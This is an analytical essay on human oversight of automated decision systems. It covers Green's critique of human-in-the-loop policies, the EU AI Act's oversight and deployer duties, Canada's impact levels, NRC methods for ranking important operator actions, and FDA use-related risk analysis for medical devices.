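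*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2021) examined 41 documents from around the world: 23 laws or proposed laws, eight pieces of official guidance, and ten documents about risk assessment tools in US criminal justice and child welfare.

Twenty of these laws restrict decisions made "solely" by automated means. The best known, Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), gives people a right, with some exceptions, not to be subject to such decisions when the effects on them are significant. An organisation may be able to avoid the restriction by having an employee click "approve". The restriction also does not cover many of the most controversial systems, such as risk scores for judges, because a person already makes the final decision.

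Another fourteen documents emphasise human discretion. For example, the company behind COMPAS, a program that predicts whether defendants will be arrested again, encourages staff to override its scores where appropriate. The remaining seven require "meaningful" human involvement. None defines the term precisely, but they suggest overseers should be able to disagree with the algorithm, understand how it works and consider other information.

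Green first objects that people usually can't provide the protection these policies are meant to ensure. London police officers who used live facial recognition judged its matches to be correct three times as often as they were. When US judges disagreed with their algorithms, it was often to detain people whom the algorithm would have released. They also often treated Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same score.

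The usual remedies also fell short. In some experiments, explanations made people trust an algorithm's advice more, even when the advice was wrong. Training reduced automation bias but didn't eliminate it.

Green's second objection is that a promise of human oversight makes bad algorithms easier to adopt. In *State v. Loomis*, the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consider COMPAS scores in sentencing as long as they used their own discretion. It upheld Loomis's sentence because the lower court would have imposed the same one without the score. Green finds this reasoning contradictory. If a score can never change a sentence, there is no reason to use it, and if it can, the court's worries about its accuracy and fairness remain.

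Leaders can also blame their staff for a system's errors. When Detroit police arrested a man because of a false facial recognition match, the police chief blamed "sloppy" investigative work, though the chief had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time.

Green therefore proposes "institutional oversight", in which an agency has to justify an algorithm before using it. Some uses would be banned. For the rest, the agency would assess how much discretion the decision needs and how trustworthy the algorithm is. A trustworthy algorithm could make most decisions that need little discretion. If a decision needs a lot of discretion and the algorithm is untrustworthy, people would decide alone. In the mixed cases, people would also decide alone unless research showed that the algorithm improved their decisions.

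If the agency wanted people and the algorithm to work together, it would have to test them together, first with members of the public in a laboratory and then with the professionals who would do the job. It would publish the results, and the public or an elected body would have to approve the system. Similarly, Cambridge, Massachusetts, already requires city departments to get the council's approval before using surveillance technology. After approval, the agency would keep monitoring how staff used the algorithm, for example by checking whether they overrode it more often for one racial group.

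One reply to Green is that people do sometimes catch errors. In a study he cites of the child welfare tool in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, staff overrode many of the algorithm's mistakes, and Michigan's reviewers may have prevented some false accusations. Another reply is that accuracy is the wrong measure for some of the nine roles. An official whose role is to listen to claimants hasn't failed if the error rate stays the same, although the agency shouldn't advertise that official as a safeguard against errors.

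A more serious problem is that Green defaults to human decision-making in the mixed cases without requiring it to pass the same test. He accepts that algorithmic advice can make people's predictions more accurate. If an agency's officials decide badly on their own, requiring strong evidence before they can use that advice may prolong the harm. A fairer test would compare the officials alone, the algorithm alone, and the officials using the algorithm.

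This is a reason to change the default, and it strengthens the case for testing. When Green wrote, he had found no policy requiring an agency to test people and an algorithm together before using the algorithm.

A law can require more than a person's presence. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (2026) contrasts GDPR Article 22, which seems to require a person in each decision, with Article 14 of the EU AI Act, which requires "effective" oversight. A supervisor who can follow a system and stop it may protect people better than an official who approves every decision without reading it.

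### Articles 14 and 26 of the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires human oversight of "high-risk" AI systems. These include safety components of products such as machines, and systems used in areas listed in Annex III, such as education, asylum and criminal proceedings. The European Commission estimated that 5–15% of AI systems on the EU market would be high-risk.

Article 14 mainly concerns the provider, which develops the system and places it on the market. The provider must design the system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. Oversight should prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, including risks from reasonably foreseeable misuse. Oversight measures must suit the system's risks, its autonomy and the setting in which it is used. The provider can build these measures into the system or identify measures for the organisation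 that uses it (the deployer) to carry out.

The provider must enable overseers, "as appropriate and proportionate", to:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and notice when it behaves unexpectedly;
- remain aware of automation bias;
- interpret the output correctly;
- disregard, override or reverse the output, or decide not to use the system;
- intervene, or bring the system to a safe stop.

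Article 14 comes close to requiring the knowledge and power that Sterz and colleagues considered necessary for effective oversight. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (2026) points out that the article requires a person to be able to override the system, which is different from requiring a person to be present.

A stricter rule applies to systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical features. At least two competent people must each confirm a match before the deployer acts on it. However, EU or national lawmakers can exempt police and border authorities if they consider the requirement disproportionate. The exemption could remove the second check in cases like the Detroit arrest, where a false match can lead police to detain the wrong person.

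Article 26 requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to give them "the necessary support". Deployers must also follow the provider's instructions, monitor the system, and suspend its use if it presents a serious enough risk.

None of these duties applies yet. They were due to take effect in August 2026, but a set of amendments called the Digital Omnibus postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already covers. The amendments did not change the wording of the oversight requirement, according to the version of the European Commission's *Article 14* consolidated on 27 July 2026.

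### Who answers for the whole system?

Crootof and colleagues used the 2021 draft of the Act as an example of how not to regulate. They objected that "nobody is really responsible for the human-machine system as a whole". The draft required the provider to build the system in a certain way, but the deployer, then called the "user", only had to follow the manual. It did not require deployers to train overseers, give them authority or protect them from fatigue.

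Article 26 now answers part of this objection. Comparing the final Act with the six kinds of operator support shows what is still missing.

| Support | What the Act requires | Who must provide it |
|---|---|---|
| Information | Overseers can understand the system's limits and its output | Provider |
| Tools | A suitable interface, with ways to override and stop the system | Provider |
| Skill | Competence and training | Deployer |
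| Authority | Authority to carry out oversight | Deployer |
| Time | Nothing specific | Probably the deployer, as "necessary support" |
| Staffing | Two people to confirm some biometric matches, otherwise nothing specific | Probably the deployer, as "necessary support" |

Suppose a company sells software that recommends which benefit claims to refuse. In the company's tests, reviewers spent five minutes on each claim and caught most of the errors. A benefits agency buys the software, trains its officials and gives them full authority to reverse a refusal. It also gives each official 200 claims to review in a seven-hour day, which leaves about two minutes per claim, and the officials miss errors that the test reviewers would have caught.

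The company can point out that it doesn't set the agency's workload, and the agency can reply that its officials were trained and had a working override. A regulator could argue that two minutes isn't "necessary support", or that the company should have told the agency how long a review takes. Both arguments seem reasonable, but Articles 14 and 26 don't set a minimum review time or expressly require anyone to test the officials and the software together under the agency's real workload.

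The criticism of the draft is therefore too strong when applied to the final Act. Providers and deployers each have duties, but there may still be no one responsible for how well the person and the system perform together. A simple fix would be for providers to state the workload at which they tested their oversight measures, and for deployers to repeat the test before exceeding that workload.

The organisation's choice of overseer can leave a similar gap. *Judges-in-the-loop* considers the possibility that courts ask judges to oversee the decision support systems they use, by reviewing each output and deciding whether to follow it. Judges have considerable authority, but each sees only their own cases, so a court would also need systemic oversight.

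Dividing the duties between provider and deployer is harder when an AI agent plans and carries out many steps. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026) proposes that people set limits before the agent starts, as well as react while it works. Under Article 26, the deployer could be responsible for setting those limits, while the provider would have to build an agent that lets the deployer set them.

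Crootof and colleagues also worried that the draft would let providers of many high-risk systems assess their own compliance. They preferred the approach US regulators take to railways, nuclear reactors and medical devices. Those regulators consider people and machines together and can refuse approval.

Courts may put some pressure on companies before the AI Act's duties apply. EU countries have until 9 December 2026 to adopt new product liability rules. According to *Doctrine as a Fixed Point*, these rules include duties to disclose evidence, and they let a court presume that a product was defective, or that it caused the harm, when technical complexity makes either too difficult to prove. The rules could make providers more careful, but they would do less to change the behaviour of an agency that overloads its officials, because the agency isn't selling a product.

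### The automation bias clause

Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, examine the Act's requirement that overseers be able to "remain aware" of automation bias. As far as they know, it is the first provision of EU law to name a cognitive bias. The Act names no other bias, although overseers may also reject good advice because it comes from a machine. The drafting history doesn't explain why lawmakers chose to name only automation bias.

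Laux and Ruschemeier's main criticism is that Article 14 makes only the provider responsible for enabling awareness of automation bias. The provider controls the interface and the instructions, but the bias also depends on how tired, busy and well trained overseers are, and on whether they have to answer for their decisions. The deployer controls much of this, so Laux and Ruschemeier argue that deployers should also have a duty to enable awareness, as part of the training and support that Article 26 requires.

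Providers may read the clause as requiring them to display a warning. A warning would be easy to add but probably not very useful, since a person can know about automation bias and still be too busy to check anything. Laux and Ruschemeier want courts and regulators to require measures that make the bias less likely, based on the word "effectively" in Article 14.

To avoid a penalty, a provider might also design the system to express so much doubt that overseers reject good recommendations, which would harm the deployer and the people affected. In signal detection terms, this would lower the overseers' threshold for objecting without improving their ability to recognise errors.

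Enforcement would also be difficult. Awareness is a state of mind, and investigators can't tell from a single wrong decision what caused it. An official who approves a wrongful refusal may have trusted the software too much, misunderstood the law or simply made a mistake. Investigators normally need many decisions or an experiment to identify a bias, and recreating an agency's work in an experiment would be expensive.

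Laux and Ruschemeier expect courts to rely on experts who review the conditions in which people worked. System logs would help these experts. If an official approved 300 recommendations in a row at four seconds each, an expert could reasonably conclude that the official had not read the files. An expert could learn much less from the logs about an official who spent ten minutes on a file and then approved the wrong result.

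Sometimes people can't agree on what the right result was. In an example that Laux and Ruschemeier take from Langer and colleagues, a provider of hiring software promises that no group's selection rate will fall below 80% of the highest group's rate. Ten men and ten women apply, and the software selects four men and three women. The women's rate of 30% is only 75% of the men's rate of 40%, which breaks the provider's rule.

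But with so few applicants, selecting one more woman would make the rates equal. The overseer might decide that the selection was fair, and EU discrimination law depends more on context than on a fixed percentage. So an overseer who accepts the software's choice might be biased towards the machine, or might have a different but defensible view of fairness.

AESIA (2025), Spain's agency for supervising AI, recommends a more practical measure in its guide to human oversight. In a "forced error mode", the system makes deliberate mistakes to test whether its users rely on it too much. Because the mistakes are deliberate, the right answers are already known. If the benefits agency plants 50 wrong refusals and its officials accept 20, they have missed 40% of them.

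The agency would have to remove the planted refusals before they reached claimants. It would also need to keep them rare, because officials who expect an error every few files will be more alert than usual. To separate automation bias from a lack of skill, it could give similar files to other officials without showing them a recommendation. If those officials make just as many mistakes, the software's influence isn't the main problem.

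### Standards and guidance

Article 14 is written in general terms, and technical standards are supposed to supply the detail. The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC are writing "harmonised" standards for the Act. Once the EU formally recognises a standard, authorities presume that a provider who follows it meets the requirements it covers. Laux and Ruschemeier want these standards to refer to current research on automation bias and on how people work with AI.

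Human oversight is now covered by the draft standard prEN 18229-3. AESIA's guide, last revised in December 2025, refers instead to prEN 18229-1, which was to cover logging, transparency and human oversight. These subjects have since been split into separate parts, and the May 2026 draft of prEN 18229-1, CEN-CENELEC's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), covers only logging. *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), from Germany's standards body DIN, gives 7 October 2026 as the deadline for the German public to comment on the draft of prEN 18229-3.

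The new draft contains terminology, requirements and guidance for any sector. However, DIN describes it as intended primarily for organisations that place AI systems on the market or put them into service, which are mainly providers. Unless the standard also covers workload, it could include detailed guidance on override controls but little on making sure people have time to use them.

Criticism raised during public consultation may not change the first edition of the oversight standard. In October 2025, to speed up delayed standards, CEN and CENELEC decided that a draft could skip its final vote if the consultation went well. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) explains that comments from the consultation would then go into the next version. The organisations called this an exceptional and temporary measure. If they use it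 for the oversight standard, providers could spend several years following a text with weaknesses that reviewers had already identified.

People also disagree about who should write these rules. The Weizenbaum Institute's *Position Paper on European AI Regulation* (2025) warns that relying heavily on standards moves regulatory power to private actors. This matters for oversight because engineers can measure how many wrongful refusals officials miss when they have two minutes per claim, but how many a society should accept is a political decision.

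AESIA's guide is one of the more detailed official documents. It isn't legally binding, and the agency plans to update it to reflect the Digital Omnibus. It recommends that the provider supply an interface and guidance on organising oversight, for the deployer to adapt to its own staff and procedures. It also recommends training staff and then assessing whether they understood the training.

The guide also makes the deployer responsible for acceptance tests, which check that the finished system meets the Act's requirements. These would be a good time to test the officials and the software together. Testing only the software could confirm that the override works, but not that officials use it when they should.

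### Matching human involvement to impact

Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making, which applies to federal agencies, specifies more clearly where a person is needed. An agency's answers to a questionnaire about its system determine which of four impact levels the system falls under. The levels depend on how much the system's decisions affect people's rights, health or finances, how long the effects last, and how easily they can be reversed.

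| Level | Impact | Typical effects | Human involvement in the 2021 version |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | Little or none | Brief and reversible | Not required in each decision |
| II | Moderate | Short-term and probably reversible | Not required in each decision |
| III | High | Lasting and difficult to reverse | People must be able to intervene at specific points, and a person must make the final decision |
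| IV | Very high | Permanent and irreversible | Same as level III |

The EU Act also requires oversight that matches the risk, but it leaves the provider to work out what that means for each high-risk system. The Canadian rule is easier to apply, and it lets an agency concentrate its staff on the most important decisions rather than trivial ones.

Even so, an agency could meet the requirement for a human final decision with an official who approves everything. Green counts the directive among the policies that rely on human discretion, and his objections to those policies apply to it. The 2021 version did require more training at higher levels, and a level IV system needed approval from the Treasury Board, a committee of ministers. This approval requirement resembles Green's proposal for institutional approval, but lacks the public review and experiments he proposes.

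At the lower levels, a wrongly stopped payment may be easy to reverse, but the effects will be brief only if the claimant can reach someone who can restart it. For such decisions, an agency might do better to have staff answer appeals quickly than check every payment in advance.

On 30 November 2026 the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, called on countries to agree that humans must always remain in control of AI. Britain plans to use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact", which would cover human oversight, the disclosure of risks and incidents, and independent checks. The negotiators will have to decide whether "control" means being able to stop a system or taking part in its individual decisions. A small, well-trained team with a reliable way to shut the system down could meet the first requirement, while the second could take thousands of officials with enough time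 to read each file.

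## How nuclear regulators find the human actions that matter most

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has an unusually explicit method for finding where safety depends on a person. It ranks individual actions, such as closing a particular valve, by how much the risk of an accident would rise if the operator failed to do them. The highest-ranked actions get the closest review of displays, procedures and training. Canada's directive on automated decisions, by contrast, sets the amount of human involvement for a whole system.

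### Three Mile Island

On 28 March 1979, a relief valve in the cooling system of a reactor at Three Mile Island, Pennsylvania, opened to release pressure and then stuck open. Cooling water escaped through it for more than two hours. A light on the control panel went out when the valve received the signal to close, and the operators took this to mean that it had closed. From another instrument, they concluded that the system held too much water. They cut back the emergency pumps, which had started automatically to replace the leaking water, and about half of the core melted.

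Someone had to notice the leak and close a second valve behind the stuck one. The operators were in the right place and had the authority to do it, but the panel showed only the signal sent to the stuck valve, not the valve's actual position.

According to the NRC's *Human Factors Issues*, many of the investigations that followed found that human factors belonged in the rules for designing, building and running nuclear plants. Human factors engineering means designing equipment, tasks and workplaces to suit what people can and can't do. US rules now require a control room that reflects "state-of-the-art human factors principles". Under the NRC's *Human Factors Engineering Program Review Model* (NUREG-0711, 2012), licence applicants have to describe how the control room will show whether relief valves are open or closed.

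### The twelve elements of a review

NRC staff use NUREG-0711 to review the human factors work behind a new plant or a major modification. It has twelve elements.

| Stage | Element | What the applicant has to show |
|---|---|---|
| Planning and analysis | Programme management | A qualified team with enough authority |
| | Operating experience review | Lessons from earlier, similar designs |
| | Function analysis and allocation | A sensible division of work between people and machines |
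| | Task analysis | What people must do, and what they need to do it |
| | Staffing and qualifications | Enough people with the right skills |
| | Treatment of important human actions | Which actions matter most, and how the design supports them |
| Design | Human-system interface design | Usable alarms, displays and controls |
| | Procedure development | Accurate procedures that people can follow |
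| | Training programme development | Training that matches the job |
| Verification and validation | Human factors verification and validation | Checks of the design, and tests with people using it |
| Implementation and operation | Design implementation | A finished plant that matches the tested design |
| | Human performance monitoring | Continued good performance after opening |

Most of these elements concern what people need. The treatment of important human actions also identifies where the plant depends on people. Applicants look for these actions in two ways.

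Nuclear regulators find the most important human actions partly through probabilistic risk assessment. Analysts list the events that could start an accident, such as a burst pipe, and estimate how often each will happen. They then estimate the probability that equipment and people will fail to deal with each event. Finally, they add up the frequencies of all the sequences that end with damaged fuel. The total is the core damage frequency, the number of such accidents they expect per reactor per year.

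The other way is deterministic. Engineers assume that a particular accident has happened and work out whether the plant can withstand it. If their analysis relies on an operator to do something, that action is important, even if it ranks low in the risk assessment. Actions that operators would take if one fault disabled several digital safety systems at once also count as important. The NRC added the deterministic method in 2012. This was sensible, because a plant's licence may depend on an action that looks minor in a statistical model.

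The resulting list affects most of the other elements. Designers have to make errors in the listed actions unlikely and easy to notice, trainers have to cover the actions, and testers build scenarios around them. Applicants should start the list early and update it, since moving a task from a machine to a person can add actions to it.

### Screening a change in four steps

Plants also change after they open. An owner may want operators to open a valve that used to open automatically, or may raise a reactor's power, which leaves operators less time to respond to an accident. The NRC's *Guidance for the Review of Changes to Human Actions* (NUREG-1764, 2007) has a four-step screening process for deciding how closely to review each affected action.

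First, analysts estimate the risk of the whole change by calculating the core damage frequency with the change in place and subtracting the current frequency. Where relevant, they do the same for accidents that would release a lot of radioactivity early. If the increase is large, the NRC will probably reject the change.

The screening continues even if overall risk rises only slightly or falls, because better equipment can lower that risk while an operator still has a demanding job. For example, boiling water reactors have a pool of water that absorbs steam in an accident. A more reliable system for cooling the pool would lower the plant's overall risk. But at most of these plants, cooling the pool still requires an operator to act, and the risk would rise steeply if the operator failed to do so.

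For a change that will last less than a year, analysts multiply the increase in risk by its duration. Suppose a repair raises the core damage frequency by 100 per million reactor-years, but only for a week. The added probability of an accident is 100 ÷ 52, or about 1.9 in a million. This falls between the NRC's boundaries for temporary changes, 0.5 and 5 in a million. The NRC acknowledges that this arithmetic, taken strictly, would allow a very large risk as long as it was brief.

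In **step 2**, analysts assess the importance of the human action separately, using two measures. Both use the plant's core damage frequency with the proposed change in place as the baseline.

Risk achievement worth = core damage frequency if the action always fails ÷ baseline

Fussell-Vesely importance = frequency of core damage sequences in which the action fails ÷ baseline

Risk achievement worth measures how many times greater the risk would be if people always failed to take a given action. Fussell-Vesely importance measures the share of present risk that involves people failing to take that action.

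In an invented example, a plant has a baseline of 2 in a million per reactor-year, and there are three actions its operators might have to take in an accident.

| Action | Core damage frequency if it always fails, per million reactor-years | Risk achievement worth | Level of review on this measure alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switch the emergency pumps to a new source of water before their tank runs dry | 400 | 200 | High |
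| Seal off a damaged steam generator | 30 | 15 | Medium |
| Connect a portable pump | 4 | 2 | Low |

The boundaries between the levels of review are roughly 100 and 10 per million reactor-years, which correspond to worths of 50 and 5 at this plant. The corresponding worths depend on a plant's baseline risk. At a plant with ten times the baseline risk, they would be 5 and 0.5, so an action with a worth of 15 would get a high level of review instead of the middle level it gets here.

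In the third step, reviewers consider qualitative factors that the calculations may have left out. They ask whether the action is new, whether operators have had trouble with it before, and whether the change leaves them with less time or more work. They also ask about displays, procedures, training, teamwork, communication and conditions such as noise or radiation. Depending on the answers, they can raise or lower the level of review by one.

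Steps 1 and 2 measure how much depends on the operator, while most of the questions in step 3 are about how well equipped the operator is. A regulator has to consider both to find where people most need support.

If the invented plant moves the controls for sealing off a steam generator from a panel of dials to a computer screen and shortens the training, reviewers could raise that action from medium to high. If the portable pump replaces one that started automatically, connecting it is a new task, and reviewers could raise it from low to medium. The core damage frequencies in the table already assume that the operator fails, so they can't reflect whether a new screen or shorter training has made failure more likely.

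Reviewers don't adjust the level automatically. In one NRC example, an operator has to open a valve that used to open by itself. If the operator already opens many similar valves, this alone isn't a significant change to the job, though a large number of such additions might be. Reviewers can also lower the level, for example from high to medium when the only effect of a change is to give operators more time to switch the emergency pumps.

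In step 4, specialists in risk and in human factors combine the results and choose a level of review. The NRC provides a table of recommended outcomes, but it isn't binding. For example, the specialists might decide that a simple, well-practised action with plenty of time needs only a medium review, despite a high worth.

### Why one measure isn't enough

Risk achievement worth can make an unreliable action look unimportant. Suppose operators at the invented plant fail to connect the portable pump 3 times in 10 because they have to drag heavy hoses across the site. Raising their failure rate to 100% only doubles the risk, because the rate was already so high.

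A simple model shows how the two measures are related. Let *p* be the probability that operators fail at an action. The sequences that involve this failure have a total frequency of *a* × *p*, and all the others have a total frequency of *b*. The baseline is then *ap* + *b*, which rises to *a* + *b* if the action always fails. It follows that

Fussell-Vesely importance = (risk achievement worth − 1) × *p* ÷ (1 − *p*).

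| Action | Chance that operators fail | Risk achievement worth | Fussell-Vesely importance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switch the emergency pumps | 1 in 1,000 | 200 | 20% |
| Seal off the steam generator | 1 in 100 | 15 | 14% |
| Connect the portable pump | 3 in 10 | 2 | 43% |

Connecting the portable pump had the lowest worth, but 43% of the plant's risk involves a failure to connect it. If operators never failed to connect it, the core damage frequency would fall from 2 to about 1.1 per million reactor-years. If they never failed to switch the emergency pumps, it would fall only to 1.6. Switching the pumps is already reliable, and reviewing it is meant to keep it reliable.

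The NRC uses whichever measure puts the action at the higher level, so the portable pump could get a closer review than its worth suggests. Reducing the pressure in a boiling water reactor by hand is a real example of such an action. In some risk assessments, sequences in which operators fail to do this account for up to 45% of the core damage frequency.

In an extreme case, analysts don't trust operators to perform an action at all and assume they always fail. The action's risk achievement worth is then exactly 1, as if it made no difference. The NRC warns reviewers not to dismiss such actions.

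Using both measures also gives some protection against bad estimates of human error, because a wrong estimate shifts the two measures in opposite directions. If operators actually fail to switch the emergency pumps 2 times in 1,000 instead of once, the worth falls from 200 to about 167, but the Fussell-Vesely importance rises from 20% to 33%. The figure of 400 per million doesn't change, because it is calculated as if operators fail every time.

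### From a ranking to a review

The level of review determines how much evidence the plant's owner has to provide. When the level is high, the review covers most of the elements in NUREG-0711, including tests of crews using the new design.

For a medium-level review, the owner has to explain how operators will know when the action is necessary, whether it has worked and when they can stop. At least one real crew then has to walk through the action at the actual controls, under realistic conditions and within the time available. For a low-level review, the NRC mainly checks that the action belongs at that level and that the plant still meets NRC regulations.

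When deciding whether to approve the change, the NRC considers the calculations, whether the plant keeps enough independent layers of protection, and how confident reviewers are that operators can do what the change requires. A plant could therefore add an important human action if its owner showed that people could perform it reliably, although the NRC generally prefers to avoid the most important ones.

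When a plant's owner doesn't submit risk calculations with a request, reviewers can estimate an action's importance themselves or consult lists of actions that tend to be important at similar plants. For pressurised water reactors, the most important actions include switching the emergency pumps to water that has collected inside the containment building. A second group contains actions that may be important depending on the plant, such as sealing off a damaged steam generator. Another action in this group is closing the valve behind a stuck-open relief valve, which the operators at Three Mile Island needed to do.

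### Plants that don't need an operator in an accident

The NRC developed these methods for large plants with a staffed control room. Many newer designs would shut down and cool themselves without help. In March 2026 the NRC announced 10 CFR Part 53, a set of licensing rules for reactors of any type. Applicants can use either these rules or the older ones, according to *NRC Finalizes a New Risk-Informed, Technology-Inclusive Regulatory Framework for Advanced Reactors*, an overview by the law firm Perkins Coie.

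The older rules require good human factors design in the control room. Part 53 requires it "in all locations where human activities are expected" to perform or support safety or emergency functions. *The human factor in licensing and operating the next generation* (Morrow and Hughes Green, 2026), by two psychologists at the NRC, quotes this requirement and describes some places where it might matter. In some proposed designs, for example, one control centre would run several reactors at different sites.

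The NRC (2026) gave another example in its reply to public comments on the rule. Some designers want operators to have other jobs around the site. A reviewer who looked only at the alarm display might find nothing wrong with it, even though an operator elsewhere in the plant wouldn't hear the alarm. Part 53 therefore requires applicants to describe how people will run the plant, as well as how they divided functions between people, automation and the plant's physical features.

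It also splits plants into two classes, based on whether the safety analysis relies on human action to deal with an accident. A plant is an "interaction-dependent-mitigation facility" if it does and a "self-reliant-mitigation facility" if it doesn't. The class affects how operators get their licences.

| | Interaction-dependent | Self-reliant |
|---|---|---|
| Type of licence | The NRC licenses each operator individually | A general licence covers qualified operators at the plant |
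| Training | The NRC approves the plant's programme | The NRC approves the plant's programme |
| When the licence ends | After six years, unless the operator renews it | When the operator leaves a job that may involve the controls |

Individually licensed operators must also pass a new examination at least every 24 months. The general licence ends when an operator leaves the job, according to eCFR's *Cessation of individual applicability*, part of a continuously updated online version of US federal regulations.

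A self-reliant plant still has operators, but it doesn't necessarily have someone on duty at all times. Its operators can direct the work of others, as senior operators do at existing plants. For both classes, the applicant proposes how many operators the plant needs, whereas the older rules set a minimum.

The split is useful because it makes applicants show whether a plant needs a person during an accident before they decide how to license its operators. It also rewards designs that remove an impossible job instead of assigning it to someone who would be blamed for failing. But a mistake in the safety analysis could put a plant in the wrong class, and its operators might then have to handle an accident that nobody expected them to.

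A commenter from Hybrid Power Technologies called the human factors requirement "astoundingly excessive" and objected that it had no criteria for success. The NRC replied that it would adjust the depth of its reviews to each design. It expected many designs to qualify as self-reliant and need little additional review. It also argued that it couldn't write detailed criteria for every kind of reactor in a rule meant to cover all of them.

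That is a fair reply, but it leaves the first applicants with more uncertainty because, as Perkins Coie points out, they will have to show that their designs are safe without earlier cases to follow. The Nuclear Energy Institute, an industry group, also worried that writing specific methods into the rule would make it hard to keep up with the state of the art. The NRC kept the methods because it needs to understand what operators do in designs where their role is unfamiliar.

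The older screening method may not suit all of these plants. Its boundaries depend on core damage frequency, which is hard to apply to a reactor whose fuel is already liquid. Part 53 also lets applicants use other systematic evaluations of risk in place of a full probabilistic assessment, and these may not produce the figures used to calculate the two importance measures. Morrow and Hughes Green report that work is under way to update the guidance on changes to important human actions.

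### What the screening can miss

A risk assessment can rank only the actions that analysts included in it. The 2007 guidance is not entirely consistent about actions that were left out. It allows reviewers to place an action provisionally at the lowest level if it is missing from the available risk models, on the grounds that analysts would normally have included anything important. Elsewhere the NRC cautions that a new action may be missing because nobody has analysed it, and that it could be highly significant.

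The NRC has several ways of catching these actions. People with experience of running plants check each request for actions that the owner didn't mention. The lists of important actions end with a general entry for anything that involves the plant's most important systems. Deterministic analysis can also identify them. These checks help, but they all depend on someone recognising that a change affects a person's job. It would be safer to start a new action at the medium level until somebody has analysed it.

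Models can also be wrong about the actions they include. A common problem is treating related failures as independent. Suppose either of two actions would prevent an accident, and operators miss each one 1 time in 100. If the failures were unrelated, they would miss both 1 time in 10,000. But a crew that misses the first action because it has misread the situation may well miss the second too. If half the crews that miss the first action also miss the second, crews will miss both 1 time in 200, which is 50 times as often.

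Each of these actions can look unimportant when analysts assess it alone, because the other seems to back it up. The NRC therefore tells analysts to assess dependent actions together, and notes that dependence is more likely when a change affects more than about five actions. It also asks them to vary their estimates of human error across the plausible range and see whether the level changes.

Accidents are too rare to check the results directly. A core damage frequency of 2 in a million per year means one accident every 500,000 years, on average, at a single reactor. The review levels are about a factor of ten apart, so small errors often don't change an action's level, but this spacing doesn't protect every action. At the invented plant, sealing off the steam generator scored 30 per million. If the true figure were a little more than three times as high, the action would need a high-level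 review.

This objection is less serious because the NRC uses the figures mainly to decide how carefully to check whether operators can do the job, and that check can involve real crews and controls. An error in the figures can still lead the NRC to review the wrong action most carefully, which is a good reason to keep the qualitative questions and the deterministic list.

Passive safety systems still depend on maintenance. The proposed Part 53 would have required applicants to state how many people they needed for maintenance and equipment checks. After the Nuclear Energy Institute called this excessive, the NRC dropped the requirement to give numbers.

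The NRC can argue that its human factors rules still apply to this work. Part 53 covers people who support "the continued availability" of safety functions, and reviews under NUREG-0711 include maintenance, testing and inspection. The 2007 lists already contain one maintenance error, the miscalibration of pressure switches that start emergency cooling at boiling water reactors. A technician who makes the same mistake on several switches can disable several backup systems at once.

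At a self-reliant plant, errors like this could account for much of the remaining human contribution to risk. Reviewers can apply risk achievement worth to them as they do to an operator's actions, by assuming that a technician has left a valve closed and recalculating the risk. If the plant can't cool itself with that valve closed, opening it after maintenance is an important human action, even though nobody has to touch it during an accident.

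## Finding critical tasks in medical devices, railways and aircraft

The nuclear ranking works because analysts have estimated how often accidents would begin and how often operators would fail to stop them. Most industries have no such figures. A company designing a new drug pump can't say how often nurses will enter the wrong dose, because no nurse has used it yet. Regulators of medical devices and railways have ways of finding where people need support without those estimates. Aircraft regulators let manufacturers assume that pilots would respond correctly, and two crashes showed how dangerous that assumption can be.

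### Use-related risk analysis for medical devices

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) considers a task critical if doing it wrongly, or not doing it, would or could seriously harm the patient or user. Risk normally combines the severity of a harm with its probability. *Applying Human Factors and Usability Engineering to Medical Devices* (2016) explains that the FDA relies on severity because the probability of a "use error" is very difficult to determine, and many of these errors aren't anticipated until someone watches people use the device.

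Infusion pumps deliver drugs and fluids into the body at a controlled rate. Human factors, including use error, are among the most commonly reported problems with them. In its guidance on these pumps, the FDA notes that many reported problems came from flaws that manufacturers could have corrected during design.

The manufacturer lists every task in a table called a use-related risk analysis. Fiala and Maiorana, of the FDA's human factors team, describe its columns in their presentation *Content of Human Factors Information in Medical Device Marketing Submissions, Final Guidance* (2026). A shortened, invented version for a hospital pump might look like this.

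| Task | Possible use error | Possible harm | Critical? | Risk control | How to test it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enter the flow rate | Types 50 instead of 5.0 | Fatal overdose | Yes | Pump rejects rates above a limit for that drug | Nurses program several prescriptions while someone interrupts them |
| Flush the line | Starts before disconnecting the patient | Sudden dose of the drug | Yes | Pump asks whether the line is disconnected | Nurses replace a line on a dummy |
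| Respond to a low battery | Doesn't hear the alarm | Treatment stops | Yes | Louder alarm and a flashing light | Alarm sounds in a noisy ward |
| Print a usage report | Chooses the wrong week | None | No | None needed | None needed |

Like the nuclear measure that assumes an operator always fails, the table starts from the failure and lists its consequences, so nobody has to estimate how often nurses type 50 instead of 5.0. But it doesn't rank the critical tasks against each other, so if a pump has thirty of them, all thirty get the same priority.

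Analysts can fill in the table by going through each task and asking what might go wrong, or by starting with a harm and working back to its causes. They also look through complaints about similar devices, watch people use them, and try out early prototypes. The FDA doesn't trust desk analysis alone because analysts often don't foresee use errors.

For each hazard, the FDA prefers a change to the design, followed by a protective feature such as an alarm. It ranks warnings and training last because people forget training and may not have the manual at hand.

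### Testing with fifteen users

When the design is final, people who represent the real users perform every critical task under realistic conditions. The testers don't ask them to think aloud, because nurses don't do that at work, and don't tell them to read the manual. Participants get the same training as real users, then wait between an hour and several days so they have time to forget some of it. The manufacturer's own employees can't normally take part.

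In a hypothetical example from the FDA, three test participants start to flush an infusion line before disconnecting it from the patient. Two others avoid the error but say the same screen confused them. The manufacturer redesigns the screen and repeats the test, and nobody makes the error. If the manufacturer had promised better instructions or more training instead, the FDA would have wanted test data showing that they worked.

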